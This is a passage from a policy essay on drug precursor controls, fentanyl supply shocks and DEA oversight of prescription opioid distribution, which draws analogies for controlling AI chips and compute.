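| 1989 | Potassium permanganate and several solvents | Cocaine | +36% | −4% | −28% |
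| 1992 | Hydrochloric and sulphuric acid | Cocaine | No change found | No change found | −29% |
| 1995 | Methyl isobutyl ketone, a solvent | Cocaine | +25% | No change found | No change found |
| 2005 | Mixtures containing acetic anhydride | Heroin | No change found | No change found | No change found |
| 2006 | Sodium permanganate | Cocaine | +100% | −35% | −22% |

The effects of the 1989 law lasted two to five years for heroin and one to two years for cocaine. Cunningham's team found no similar change in the price or purity of marijuana, which needs no chemical processing. This supports the view that the chemical controls caused the change in cocaine. But Colombia had also begun a major crackdown on the Medellín cartel in August 1989, which could have raised the price of cocaine without affecting marijuana. According to Giommoni, the heroin study had no comparison series, so the evidence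 for its larger figures is weaker.

The 2005 rule closed a gap in the 1989 law, which did not cover acetic anhydride mixed with other chemicals. The rule probably had no effect, because heroin producers were not using such mixtures. Giommoni and colleagues suggest it might still have been worthwhile, since it removed an option producers could have turned to later.

Cocaine producers eventually turned to sodium permanganate, which does the same job as potassium permanganate. American production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s. From December 2006 the US government required distributors to register with the DEA and keep records of domestic transactions of 55 kilograms or more and international ones of 500 kilograms or more. This administrative rule applied to a chemical with ordinary industrial uses and did not cover smaller sales.

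The reported effects are large for so modest a rule. Besides changes in price and purity, Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan found that the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 percent, a drop the Partnership to End Addiction (2016) puts at 1.9 million people. The number who had used it in the past month fell by 29 percent. Another study found fewer hospital stays among mothers and newborns. The studies followed these outcomes for five to eight years and found little or no return to earlier levels.

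### Did the 2006 rule cause the fall?

The fall in American cocaine use is well established. In *Cocaine's fall and marijuana's rise*, Caulkins, Kilmer and colleagues give central estimates of 322 metric tons consumed in 2006 and 145 in 2010. They relied heavily on drug tests of people under arrest because household surveys miss most heavy users. The ranges are wide (208 to 494 tons for 2006, and 92 to 227 for 2010), but the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy also reported that positive cocaine tests in workplaces fell by 68 percent between 2006 and mid-2010.

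It is less certain that the sodium permanganate control caused this. Cunningham's team used interrupted time series, as in most of the methamphetamine studies. In the study of cocaine users, they also compared the results with the numbers of heroin and marijuana users, which did not change. A general decline in drug use is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some other event could have affected only cocaine at about the same time.

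Jonathan Caulkins, a leading American drug-policy researcher, was supportive of the study in his *Commentary on Cunningham et al. (2015)* (2015), but asked in the subtitle whether the result was a "miracle from a black box". According to Giommoni, Caulkins thought the study was either the century's most important paper on drug policy or wrong. To verify the result, he wanted other researchers to reproduce it, test it with data from other countries, and look for different kinds of evidence, such as interviews.

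Giommoni's own main objection is about timing. Radiocarbon studies suggest that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, yet the team found effects on retail price and purity as soon as the rule began. They attributed this to producers having no stockpiles of the chemical. Giommoni doubts that a dealer in New York would adjust his prices the moment a Colombian laboratory ran short, and he thinks that a delay of even six to twelve months would require the team to reconsider their conclusions. The objection is weakened a little because the 18 to 24 months are counted from the harvest, and laboratories use permanganate later. Wholesalers might also raise prices in anticipation of a shortage. But neither point easily explains an immediate effect on purity.

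His second objection is that the team dismissed other explanations too quickly. Juan Manuel Santos became Colombia's defence minister in July 2006 and shifted the emphasis of drug policy from destroying crops to attacking cocaine production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009, Colombian seizures rose by 60 percent and laboratory closures by 26 percent. Giommoni also found an inconsistency in the team's work on Mexico. Two papers date the start of the pseudoephedrine restrictions to November 2005. A third uses January 2005, when the government had only decided to act, and that date coincides with a sudden change in the data. He wants an explanation but does not accuse the team of manipulation. Cunningham's team do not appear to have published a separate reply.

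Caulkins and colleagues point to a shortage of coca itself. American estimates of the Colombian leaf available for cocaine fell by 52 percent between 2006 and 2010, and UN estimates fell by 41 percent. Workers pulled up 95,634 hectares of coca by hand in 2008, up from 6,234 in 2004. Allowing for the time cocaine takes to get from field to street, this fits the consumption figures rather well, since the largest annual drop, from 282 to 200 metric tons, came in 2008. A chemical shortage could reduce the harvest indirectly, if laboratories bought less leaf, but mass eradication is a much more direct explanation.

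The price rise may also have been too small to explain why cocaine consumption fell by about half. *Uncle Sam's Cocaine Nosedive* (Kilmer, 2016) puts the rise in the purity-adjusted retail price at more than 40 percent, well short of the 100 percent that Cunningham's team report. The price had fallen 40 percent between 2000 and 2006, so a 40 percent rise would have left cocaine cheaper than it was in 2000. At the illustrative elasticity of −0.5 used earlier, a 40 percent price increase would reduce consumption by about 15 percent, and a doubling would reduce it by 29 percent. Unless cocaine users are far more sensitive to price than that, many of them must have cut back for other reasons.

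Kilmer lists twelve possible causes of the decline, including eradication, seizures, turmoil in Mexico, growing demand outside the United States and the permanganate rule. He suggests that several of them may have combined to produce it, and stresses that researchers have reached no consensus. The rule may well have contributed, but the evidence does not justify crediting it with the whole decline.

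Other countries could provide a better test. They too buy cocaine from South America, so if producers ran short of permanganate, prices should have risen and purity fallen there as well. There is a hint of this in Britain. *World cocaine market 'in retreat'?* (Brooks, 2009) cites a BBC report that the wholesale price there had risen from £39,000 to £45,000 a kilogram since late 2008. However, the rise came two years after the American rule, the British authorities credited their own seizures, and evidence from one country is too little to settle the question.

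### Cocaine supply now

The longest of the cocaine studies ends around 2014, as the market was beginning to change. *Systematic review of nephrotoxicity of drugs of abuse, 2005–2016*, a medical review, reports that American cocaine use rose in 2014 and 2015 as Colombian farmers planted more coca, though it remained below its 2006 level. At the start of 2015 the price was still very high and purity very low, which is consistent with a long-lasting disruption. The evidence over a longer period is less favourable, as *Age of Onset and Its Related Factors in Cocaine or Methamphetamine Use*, based on a national health survey, found that past-month cocaine use rose between 2005 and 2018.

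The permanganate rule did not stop cocaine production from growing enormously once coca was plentiful again. In its World Drug Report 2025, the UN drug office estimated that the world produced 3,708 metric tons of cocaine in 2023, a record and about a third more than in 2022. In November 2025 authorities in Panama seized about 12 tons on a single vessel bound for the United States, according to a photo caption in The Intercept's *Legalizing Cocaine Is the Only Way to End the Drug War* (2025).

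### What makes a control last

Having few makers helps, because officials can identify them and negotiate with each one, but it is not enough. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine also had few makers, and Haislip was confident that the same strategy would work against methamphetamine. It failed partly because lawful demand for cold medicine led Congress to leave exemptions that traffickers exploited. Methaqualone had so little medical value by the early 1980s that governments could end production, leaving no lawful trade to divert. Chipmaking machines, the clearest AI example of an input with few makers, are more like ephedrine, because lawful demand for the chips they produce is huge.

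A control's effects also last longer when the input is hard to replace, which is part of Giommoni and colleagues' explanation for the longer effects of the heroin and cocaine controls. But the first permanganate control affected cocaine for only a year or two, and that effect ended long before sodium permanganate came into wide use. Producers must have coped some other way, probably by getting the original chemical from suppliers outside the United States.

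Demand for the drug may matter most. *Assessing Efforts to Reduce the Demand for Imported Illegal Drugs* (Caulkins, 2016), testimony to the US Senate, put LSD among the minor drugs with relatively small markets, whereas Americans spent around $28 billion on cocaine in 2010. A small market offers less reward for solving a difficult production problem. Methaqualone is a partial exception, because Haislip valued the illegal trade at $2 billion or more. However, its American users had easy alternatives. In South Africa, where demand persisted, illegal laboratories appeared even though the factories had closed. In this respect, powerful AI looks much more like cocaine than LSD, because companies and governments already spend vast sums to obtain it.

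Finally, the methaqualone campaign needed the cooperation of foreign governments that had little to lose. Hungary was giving up exports of a drug it did not use. China resisted longer, but its methaqualone trade was too small to be worth public embarrassment. A government that saw advanced AI as a source of military or economic power would have far more to lose, and publicity alone probably would not change its mind.

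## Fentanyl: Chinese controls, a supply shock and stronger substitutes

China gave up a small export trade in the methaqualone campaign, and the drug all but disappeared from the United States. American officials have since sought similar help from China against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain and anaesthesia. Fentanyl is about fifty times as potent as heroin and is made from chemicals rather than poppies. Annual American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years. In mid-2023 they began to fall quickly, which surprised almost everyone. One group of researchers argues that a fentanyl shortage explains much of the fall and, more tentatively, that China caused the shortage. If both claims are right, ingredient control has probably saved more lives in this case than in any earlier one.

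### From finished fentanyl to its ingredients

Fentanyl use surged after 2012, following earlier waves of prescription opioid and heroin use, according to Felbab-Brown's *The Fentanyl Crisis* (2025). Few users had asked for fentanyl. The Foreign Affairs essay *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026) says dealers in the United States and Canada switched to it because it was cheaper than heroin. They later pressed it into counterfeit pills and mixed it into cocaine and methamphetamine, so it reached people who had no tolerance to opioids.

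Much of the early supply came directly from China, where chemists could get round a ban by slightly altering the molecule. In 2019 China responded with class-wide scheduling, which bans any variant that changes a basic molecular structure in specified ways. New variants are therefore illegal as soon as they are made, without the case-by-case proof that the American rule on analogues requires.

The rule seems to have curbed Chinese exports of fentanyl. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how the main risk then moved from the finished drug to Chinese precursors, brokers and money launderers serving producers abroad, especially in Mexico. American deaths from synthetic opioids still rose for several years after the control.

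Precursors are harder to control than the finished drug because the industry that makes them also supplies medicines, pesticides and plastics. As with P2P, producers can also switch to unlisted or simpler chemicals, and China has responded by extending its lists to chemicals used earlier in production. A notice that took effect in September 2024 covered seven chemicals, including norfentanyl, which is closely related to the finished drug. Another, in July 2025, added two simpler chemicals, 4-piperidone and a variant of it. Liu regards these notices as proof that Beijing can extend its controls, but not that it enforces them. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), saying that the company had turned to other business and sold few controlled chemicals, but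 that selling them was still "not much trouble".

### Evidence of a shortage

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science, Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and colleagues (2026) argue that a major disruption hit the fentanyl trade in mid- or late 2023 and sharply reduced deaths in the United States and Canada. They are less certain about the cause, describing the disruption as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

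By their figures, American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. The final official counts are 72,776 for 2023 and 47,735 for 2024, a fall of 34 percent. The 76,000 figure is probably for the worst twelve-month period.

Purity fell at about the same time. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, reports that the average purity of seized fentanyl powder rose during 2022, reached about 25 percent in early 2023, and fell to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Pill purity also correlated strongly with the death rate. Dealers who run short of a drug often dilute it rather than raise the price. This may explain why the street price did not rise, which would otherwise be evidence against a shortage. If the price of powder stays the same, a drop in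 purity from 25 to 11 percent makes the fentanyl in it about 2.3 times as expensive. That figure is rough because some of the samples come from wholesale seizures, which are usually purer, so a change in the share of wholesale samples would shift the average.

Seizures peaked in the first half of 2023 and had fallen 37 percent by the second half of 2024. Fewer seizures can also result from less enforcement. In Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026), a senior US drug enforcement official attributes the decline to the Trump administration's reassignment of thousands of agents to immigration work. But this cannot explain the fall through 2024, because Trump took office in January 2025.

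Drug users noticed a shortage too. In *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter counted threads containing the word "drought" in Reddit's fentanyl forum. They found 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1 percent) between January 2020 and June 2023, and 143 of 3,993 (about 3.6 percent) between July 2023 and October 2024. The later figure may be too low because moderators banned posts about shortages for a time.

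In Canada, opioid deaths began to decline in the third quarter of 2023. Ambulance calls for suspected opioid poisoning and hospital admissions also fell. Laboratories found that dealers were replacing fentanyl with related drugs, as they might if fentanyl were scarce.

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity doesn't mean lower supply, since dealers may be selling as many bags and pills as before with less fentanyl in each. But if they sell the same number at less than half the strength, they are selling less than half as much fentanyl, which is all that Vangelov and colleagues' argument requires. Filter's objection to the Reddit evidence is stronger, because Reddit users don't represent fentanyl users in general, as the researchers acknowledge. No single indicator is strong, but it is hard to think of another reason why all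 of them would change within about a year.

### Did China cause it?

The argument for a Chinese cause depends mainly on evidence from Canada. Mexican traffickers supply most American fentanyl, but Canadian groups make much of their own, so a crackdown at the Mexican border should have had little effect in Canada. Producers in Mexico and Canada both get precursors from China, so China is the obvious place to look for a common cause.

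The difficulty is that Presidents Biden and Xi announced their agreement on fentanyl in November 2023, months after deaths had started to fall. Vanda Felbab-Brown told The Philadelphia Inquirer that relations between the two governments were still tense when the decline began, and that Beijing would have wanted to publicise any crackdown. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the Science paper, replied that China may have started before the announcement. Prescott (2026), who took part in the White House deliberations, offers some support for this in *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn't*. He says the summit followed months of quiet diplomacy that had already begun to produce results. But he is defending a policy he helped to make, and he doesn't identify a Chinese enforcement action from the first half of 2023.

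The other evidence doesn't either. The Chinese embassy says that the government shut down 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements, but its count starts in October 2023. Reuter, who co-wrote the paper, has since cited a DEA assessment that many Mexican producers were having trouble obtaining key precursors, but that assessment describes 2024. American prosecutors did charge three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023, and the charges could have frightened other suppliers without any action by Beijing, though this is speculation.

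The dates better fit a more cautious claim, that China may not have started the shortage but its later enforcement could have deepened or prolonged it. In NPR's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026), the epidemiologist Nabarun Dasgupta says that deaths fell fastest between early 2024 and spring 2025, after the summit. NPR also lists Felbab-Brown among the experts who credit the agreement with disrupting the flow of chemicals, so her doubts seem to be more about how the decline began than about whether China helped.

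NSDPI's *Cartel Decapitation Disrupts Fentanyl Supply Chains* (2026) proposes a Mexican cause instead. The capture of Ovidio Guzmán López, a leader of the Sinaloa cartel, destabilised the largest fentanyl producer in 2023, and NSDPI argues that this fits the turning point that spring better than any precursor rule. The capture probably does fit the American dates better, but it can't easily explain why deaths fell in Canada, and NSDPI itself expects the effects of such arrests to be temporary.

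The length of the shortage is puzzling, whatever caused it. According to NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills*, Mexico already imports fentanyl precursors from India as well as China, so producers should have been able to switch. Controls on methamphetamine ingredients typically lost their effect within two years. Jonathan Caulkins, who helped write the Science paper, told the Inter-American Dialogue that he did not know why traffickers had failed to find another source. He suspects that later enforcement in Mexico, the United States and Canada helped keep supply down.

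### Other reasons for the fall in deaths

Even if fentanyl did become scarce, other changes may have saved many of the lives. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, points out that death rates peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 in 2021 and in 20 more before mid-2023. A shock in the summer of 2023 cannot have started the decline in those 45 states, but it could have accelerated it, and in every region the sharpest slowdown in deaths came in 2024. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, describe the national downturn as speeding up the fall in states already past their peak and reversing the rise in others.

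A 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws on work by Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who see the decline partly as a return to normal after COVID-19. The pandemic disrupted treatment and people's lives, and may also have hastened the deaths of the most vulnerable users, leaving fewer people at high risk. The Foreign Affairs essay, apparently written by three of the Science paper's six authors, replies that the downturn began well after lockdowns ended and continued for two years. This answers the claim about disruption well, but is weaker against the claim about vulnerable users, since a smaller group at risk could keep deaths low for years.

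Midgette and Reuter find less evidence for two popular explanations:

- Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without prescription in the United States in 2023. But the share of naloxone-related ambulance calls in which somebody had given it before the crew arrived rose only from about 16 to 20 percent, and better record-keeping may account for much of that. Canada had made naloxone available in 2016, with no such fall in deaths until 2023.
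- The government also made it easier to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed.

They give more weight to the spread of xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that dealers mix into fentanyl. The share of fentanyl powder samples containing it rose from about 20 percent to almost 40 percent in two years. Xylazine causes severe wounds, and in one set of interviews 46 of 52 users reported taking less, changing how they took the drug or stopping. It also spread from east to west, as the decline in deaths did. But the evidence is mostly qualitative, and dealers might have added more xylazine because they were short of fentanyl. In that case, xylazine would be one of the ways the shortage reduced deaths.

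Reuter co-wrote the Science paper, yet he and Midgette still call the decline in deaths "largely a puzzle". They expect the explanation to be some combination of changes in supply, changes in behaviour and the work of community organisations. The evidence for a shortage is good, but how much it contributed to the fall in deaths is unknown, and the evidence that the shortage had a Chinese cause is much weaker.

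### Deaths and new drugs in 2026

The decline has continued, though more slowly. The figures below come from Liu and Dasgupta, and those for 2025 and 2026 are provisional.

| Period | All drug overdose deaths | Deaths involving synthetic opioids |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 105,007 | 72,776 |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 47,735 |
| 2025 | 69,973 | 38,084 |
| Year to April 2026 | 66,937 | Not available |

Between 2023 and 2025, total drug deaths fell by about 35,000, and deaths involving synthetic opioids fell by almost exactly the same number. The cause was therefore specific to the fentanyl market or to people who use fentanyl, since a general improvement in health care or living conditions should also have reduced deaths from other drugs.

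Overdose deaths rose in some places. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports increases of 10 percent or more in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado. Jennings's *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (2026) reports that deaths rose in 430 counties and fell in 842 between the year ending in March 2025 and the year ending in March 2026.

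Tanz, Whitley, Larkin and colleagues (2026) provide a possible reason in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes*. They tracked the concentration of fentanyl in urine samples from people in addiction treatment. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, it fell by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South. In the West it fell by 59 percent until the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 percent, to about 50 percent above its starting level. Western dealers also moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is generally stronger. The concentrations depend on how much patients consumed as well as what dealers sold, but they suggest that the shortage in the West lasted less than two years.

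Stronger opioids are also appearing. Carfentanil, a relative of fentanyl that veterinarians use on very large animals, is roughly 100 times as potent as fentanyl. China brought it under control in 2017. American deaths dipped slightly in 2018, then rose again. The most recent counts are local. NDEWS's *Sentinel Site Report* (2026) collects several. Ohio's state crime laboratory found carfentanil in 40 samples in 2024 and in 199 in the first nine months of 2025. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, it was present in 62 of 723 opioid deaths in 2025 and in 6 of the first 63 in 2026. But Texas reported no increase, and in Florida carfentanil was much less common than during an outbreak in 2016 and 2017. New York's figures rose partly because its medical examiner began testing for the drug routinely.

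Nitazenes are a separate family of synthetic opioids, some of them stronger than fentanyl. They have a different basic structure and require different ingredients, so bans on fentanyl-type drugs as a class and controls on fentanyl precursors don't cover them. The Cato commentary says that nitazenes are turning up more often in toxicology reports and criticises Vangelov and colleagues for not considering them as a replacement for fentanyl. Other drugs may follow. According to Ground News' *Fatal drug overdoses fall for third straight year*, a forensic research centre identified 23 new drugs in the first five months of 2026, including cychlorphine, an opioid up to ten times as strong as fentanyl.

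So far these substitutes have not replaced enough of the missing fentanyl to show up in national deaths. Filter argues that they eventually will, and that supply disruptions usually create new harms that cancel out the benefits. It cites Australia's heroin shortage of 2000, after which methamphetamine use rose. Reuter told Filter he remains confident that the shortage still brought substantial benefits.

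### The iron law of prohibition

Critics of drug enforcement often see carfentanil and nitazenes as examples of the "iron law of prohibition". Richard Cowan, an American campaigner against drug laws, coined the phrase in 1986 for the idea that harsher enforcement leads to more potent drugs. The reasoning is that smugglers' costs depend largely on bulk while buyers pay for the effect, so stronger drugs are more profitable to smuggle.

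Suppose that bribes, couriers and expected losses cost a trafficker $10,000 for each kilogram smuggled across a border, whatever the drug. If a kilogram of heroin makes 20,000 doses, smuggling adds 50 cents to the cost of each. A kilogram of a drug fifty times as potent makes a million doses, so smuggling adds only one cent. If tougher enforcement doubles the cost per kilogram, a dose of heroin costs another 50 cents to supply, while a dose of the stronger drug costs one more cent. These numbers are invented, but tougher enforcement increases the stronger drug's cost advantage whenever both drugs cost the same per kilogram to smuggle. Bootleggers under American alcohol prohibition had the same reason to prefer spirits to beer.

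The replacement of heroin by fentanyl fits this well, as does the appearance of carfentanil and other fentanyl relatives in Canada and the United States during the recent shortage. But fentanyl was also cheaper to produce than heroin, so dealers had a reason to switch even if smuggling had cost nothing. And heroin is illegal almost everywhere, yet the Foreign Affairs essay describes illegally made fentanyl as largely a North American problem. If prohibition alone were enough to cause a fentanyl epidemic, Europe should have had a similar one.

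The law is also a poor predictor of what users receive. When supply tightened after 2023, fentanyl powder fell to less than half its earlier purity. Methamphetamine purity collapsed in the same way in 1995. Traffickers gain by smuggling concentrated drugs, but dealers who run short gain by diluting them before sale. Potency doesn't guarantee supply either. LSD is easy to smuggle because a tiny quantity is active, yet American use fell steeply after police arrested the operators of one laboratory.

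A narrower version of the law is easier to defend. Enforcement against transport favours compact drugs if producers can make them and buyers will accept them. This does not mean that every successful control makes street drugs stronger, or that a stronger substitute will always appear in large quantities.

### A rival's help and a smaller cargo

The first lesson for AI is that controls at the top of a supply chain are vulnerable when they depend on a rival state's cooperation. Reuter told Domino Theory that the United States and China have unequal interests in fentanyl, because the deaths are in the United States while China reports no domestic fentanyl problem. China gave up little by helping, since precursor makers are a tiny part of its economy, and it can use further help as a bargaining chip. In November 2025, it announced that exports of certain precursors to North America would require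 licences, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. It could relax such rules in a later dispute. An agreement to limit AI training would have the same weakness. It would also need better verification, because American researchers still can't tell whether China acted before June 2023, even with death records, seized drugs and users' own reports.

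The second lesson is that a more potent drug can be smuggled in smaller quantities. One kilogram of fentanyl can replace about fifty of heroin, so a border force has far fewer and smaller packages to find. Algorithmic efficiency similarly reduces the number of chips that AI developers need. If customs officers stopped nine in ten smuggled chips, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cancel the effect. Drug dealers have some reason to avoid extreme potency, because it kills their customers, but AI developers have no similar reason to avoid efficient methods. Developers look for such methods even where chips are legal, because efficient methods save money.

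## Prescription opioids: when licensed companies were the leak

Most of the fentanyl in American street drugs comes from unlicensed producers, but the opioid pills that preceded it came from licensed companies. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that overdose deaths from prescription painkillers nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. These pills started out inside the closed distribution system, so they show how licensing performs when licensed companies earn more by selling more.

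The best-known pill was OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996. It contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and releases it over 12 hours, but users found that crushing the pill released the whole dose at once. Purdue told doctors that addiction was rare. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, note that an important "study" in Purdue's advertising was a letter of about 100 words to a medical journal. OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002.

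### Five controls on a pill

The DEA has more than 1.7 million registrants, from drug makers to individual doctors. The agency inspected manufacturers and distributors before registering them, but rarely doctors or pharmacists. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), only two DEA field divisions routinely investigated new pharmacies. The rest approved any pharmacy with a valid state licence. Applicants had to disclose past misconduct, but the DEA generally accepted their answers without checking them. Somebody who lost a registration could apply for another the next day. One doctor who reapplied after moving to a different state got a new registration despite the concerns of the DEA office that had revoked his first.

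The DEA also sets a yearly national production quota for each Schedule I and II drug and divides it among manufacturers. The quota should match legitimate need, but need is hard to observe. Under its rules, the agency had to consider recent sales and their trend, so pills that careless or corrupt doctors prescribed counted as evidence that the country needed more. The oxycodone quota rose from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013. The 2013 quota was enough for about 15 billion 10-milligram doses, or nearly 50 for every American, though some of it went into exports and stocks.

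The DEA could have held the quota down. Its rules allowed it to consider "any relevant factor", and in 2002 it gave Purdue less oxycodone than the company had asked for. But it made no large cut until 2017, when it reduced the oxycodone quota by about a quarter. In 2003 it had told congressional auditors that it was hard to limit abuse without leaving patients short of painkillers. This is a fair point, because a national quota reduces the supply to both cancer patients and drug dealers.

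A pharmacy or distributor buying a Schedule II drug must send its supplier an official order form, which ties the shipment to two registered parties. Until October 2014, pills that combined the opioid hydrocodone with another painkiller were in Schedule III and did not need the form. The forms seem to have worked as intended for oxycodone, since the shipments that later caused scandal went to registered pharmacies. But the form only identifies the buyer, so suppliers cannot use it to check whether the buyer's customers are patients.

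Manufacturers and distributors must also report their sales to a DEA database called ARCOS (Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System). It dates from the 1970s and receives about 90 million transactions a year. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so investigators could wait a year for complete figures. ARCOS also left out some opioids, including tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners detected in 949 people who died of overdoses.

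The last control is the suspicious-order report. Companies must tell the DEA about orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and must not fill them. In 2008 the agency created a central database for these reports, which one DEA manager called a "joke". When the Inspector General's staff examined the database, it held reports from eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Nearly all the others sent their reports to local DEA offices, as the regulations required, but the staff at those offices could not find them.

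### Thirteen million pills to one pharmacy

Some pills were stolen, but most of those in the official inquiries left the factory within quota and reached a registered pharmacy through a recorded sale. They entered the illegal market later, through forged prescriptions, overprescribing and "doctor shopping", in which a user visits one doctor after another until one prescribes the drug. Some clinics, known as pill mills, existed mainly to supply prescriptions without a medical reason, and some pharmacies worked with them.

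The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) reports that distributors shipped more than 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to West Virginia between 2007 and 2012, over 400 for each resident. The state had the country's highest rate of fatal overdoses. Williamson, a town there of about 3,000 people, received 20.8 million opioid pills in ten years, or nearly two per resident per day.

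The Sav-Rite pharmacy in Kermit, a town of 406 people, received about 13 million pills between 2006 and 2012. In 2007 one distributor, McKesson, sent it an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day. A rural pharmacy serves people from well beyond the town, so these figures do not measure what residents took. But Sav-Rite received more than seven times as many pills a year as the busiest of the four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same postal area.

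Three companies (McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen) controlled about 85 percent of American drug distribution. By 2005 the DEA had recognised them as a chokepoint and began using meetings and letters to warn distributors about their duties. The companies' own checks were often poor. McKesson's file on the Sav-Rite pharmacy contained one document, a statement from the owner that he filled only legitimate prescriptions. In June 2008 Cardinal raised the monthly hydrocodone limit for a Williamson pharmacy five times in two weeks, to 155,000 pills, and recorded no reason. McKesson sent the DEA no suspicious-order reports about West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, then sent more than 10,000 over roughly the next four years.

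Distributors could reduce the flow when they tried. H.D. Smith, a smaller company, increased its monthly hydrocodone shipments to another Williamson pharmacy from 19,100 pills to 224,400 within five months in 2007. After H.D. Smith introduced limits in 2008, the pharmacy could buy fewer than 50,000 pills a month from it. But a limit at one company did less than the same limit at every company would have, because a pharmacy that lost one supplier could often find another. The DEA did not tell distributors which customers it suspected, out of concern for the pharmacies' right to due process.

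Drug makers and distributors both defended themselves by pointing to decisions others had made. Drug makers argued in court that they had produced only what the DEA allowed, as Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports. The distributors' trade association also blamed the rising quotas, according to Chain Drug Review's *HDA's statement on Inspector General's DEA report*. Distributors added that licensed doctors determined demand. But according to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives (2018) hearing, distributors had their own legal duty to know their customers. The government had approved the total, as the companies said, but a national quota did not entitle anyone to send so much of it to Kermit.

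### Why the records did not stop the shipments

The DEA had the Kermit figures in its ARCOS database. Its acting head, Robert Patterson, agreed at a 2018 hearing that anyone who looked at the raw data would have noticed them. But before about 2010, the agency mostly used the database to strengthen cases against suspects it had already identified. Officials blamed this on errors in companies' reports and the work needed to correct them. That explains only part of the failure, because the DEA could search the data when it wanted to. In January 2006, its officials used sales figures from the previous October to question McKesson about pharmacies in Florida.

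The DEA was also short of staff. In 2006 it had two investigators in West Virginia working on the diversion of medicines. Headquarters judged field offices nationwide on whether they completed a fixed schedule of inspections, which left little time to follow up local suspicions. One office ran its own campaign against pharmacies selling large numbers of pills and persuaded 134 registrants to give up their registrations, but the manager in charge felt that her superiors just wanted the scheduled inspections done.

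Even after the authorities identified a suspect pharmacy, they could leave it open for years. In March 2009 federal agents raided a second Sav-Rite pharmacy, two miles from the first and under the same owner, and forced it to close. The original stayed open for more than two years and received another one to two million pills. The House Energy and Commerce Committee could not fully establish why, but it suspected that a criminal investigation had delayed action by the DEA. Patterson testified that prosecutors often asked the agency to wait while they gathered evidence.

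The DEA's quickest option is an immediate suspension order, which stops a registrant from handling controlled drugs. The alternative, an order to show cause, starts proceedings to revoke a registration but lets the business keep operating in the meantime. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took almost ten months on average to make a final decision after a judge's recommendation.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
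|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Part of the fall after 2012 reflects the end of a crackdown on Florida's pill mills. The DEA suspended 63 registrations and closed at least 40 pain clinics during the crackdown, then issued only one suspension order in Florida over the next five years. In February 2012 a judge temporarily blocked an order against Cardinal because the DEA had not shown him enough evidence. He reversed his decision later that month after seeing the rest of the evidence. The agency's lawyers became more cautious and often wanted testimony from medical experts, while investigators complained that delays were costing lives. Relations between them got so bad that some field staff stopped referring cases. The DEA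 also cited falling prescriptions and registrants voluntarily giving up their registrations as reasons for the fall.

Congress then made suspension harder. The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016 requires the DEA to show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse. Patterson thought investigators could no longer meet this test if the harm had occurred a year earlier. The Justice Department later asked Congress to replace it with "probable cause", a lower and more familiar standard. The table shows that most of the decline in suspensions came at least two years before the law passed, although critics often blame the law for it. The law more likely made it difficult for the number of suspensions to recover.

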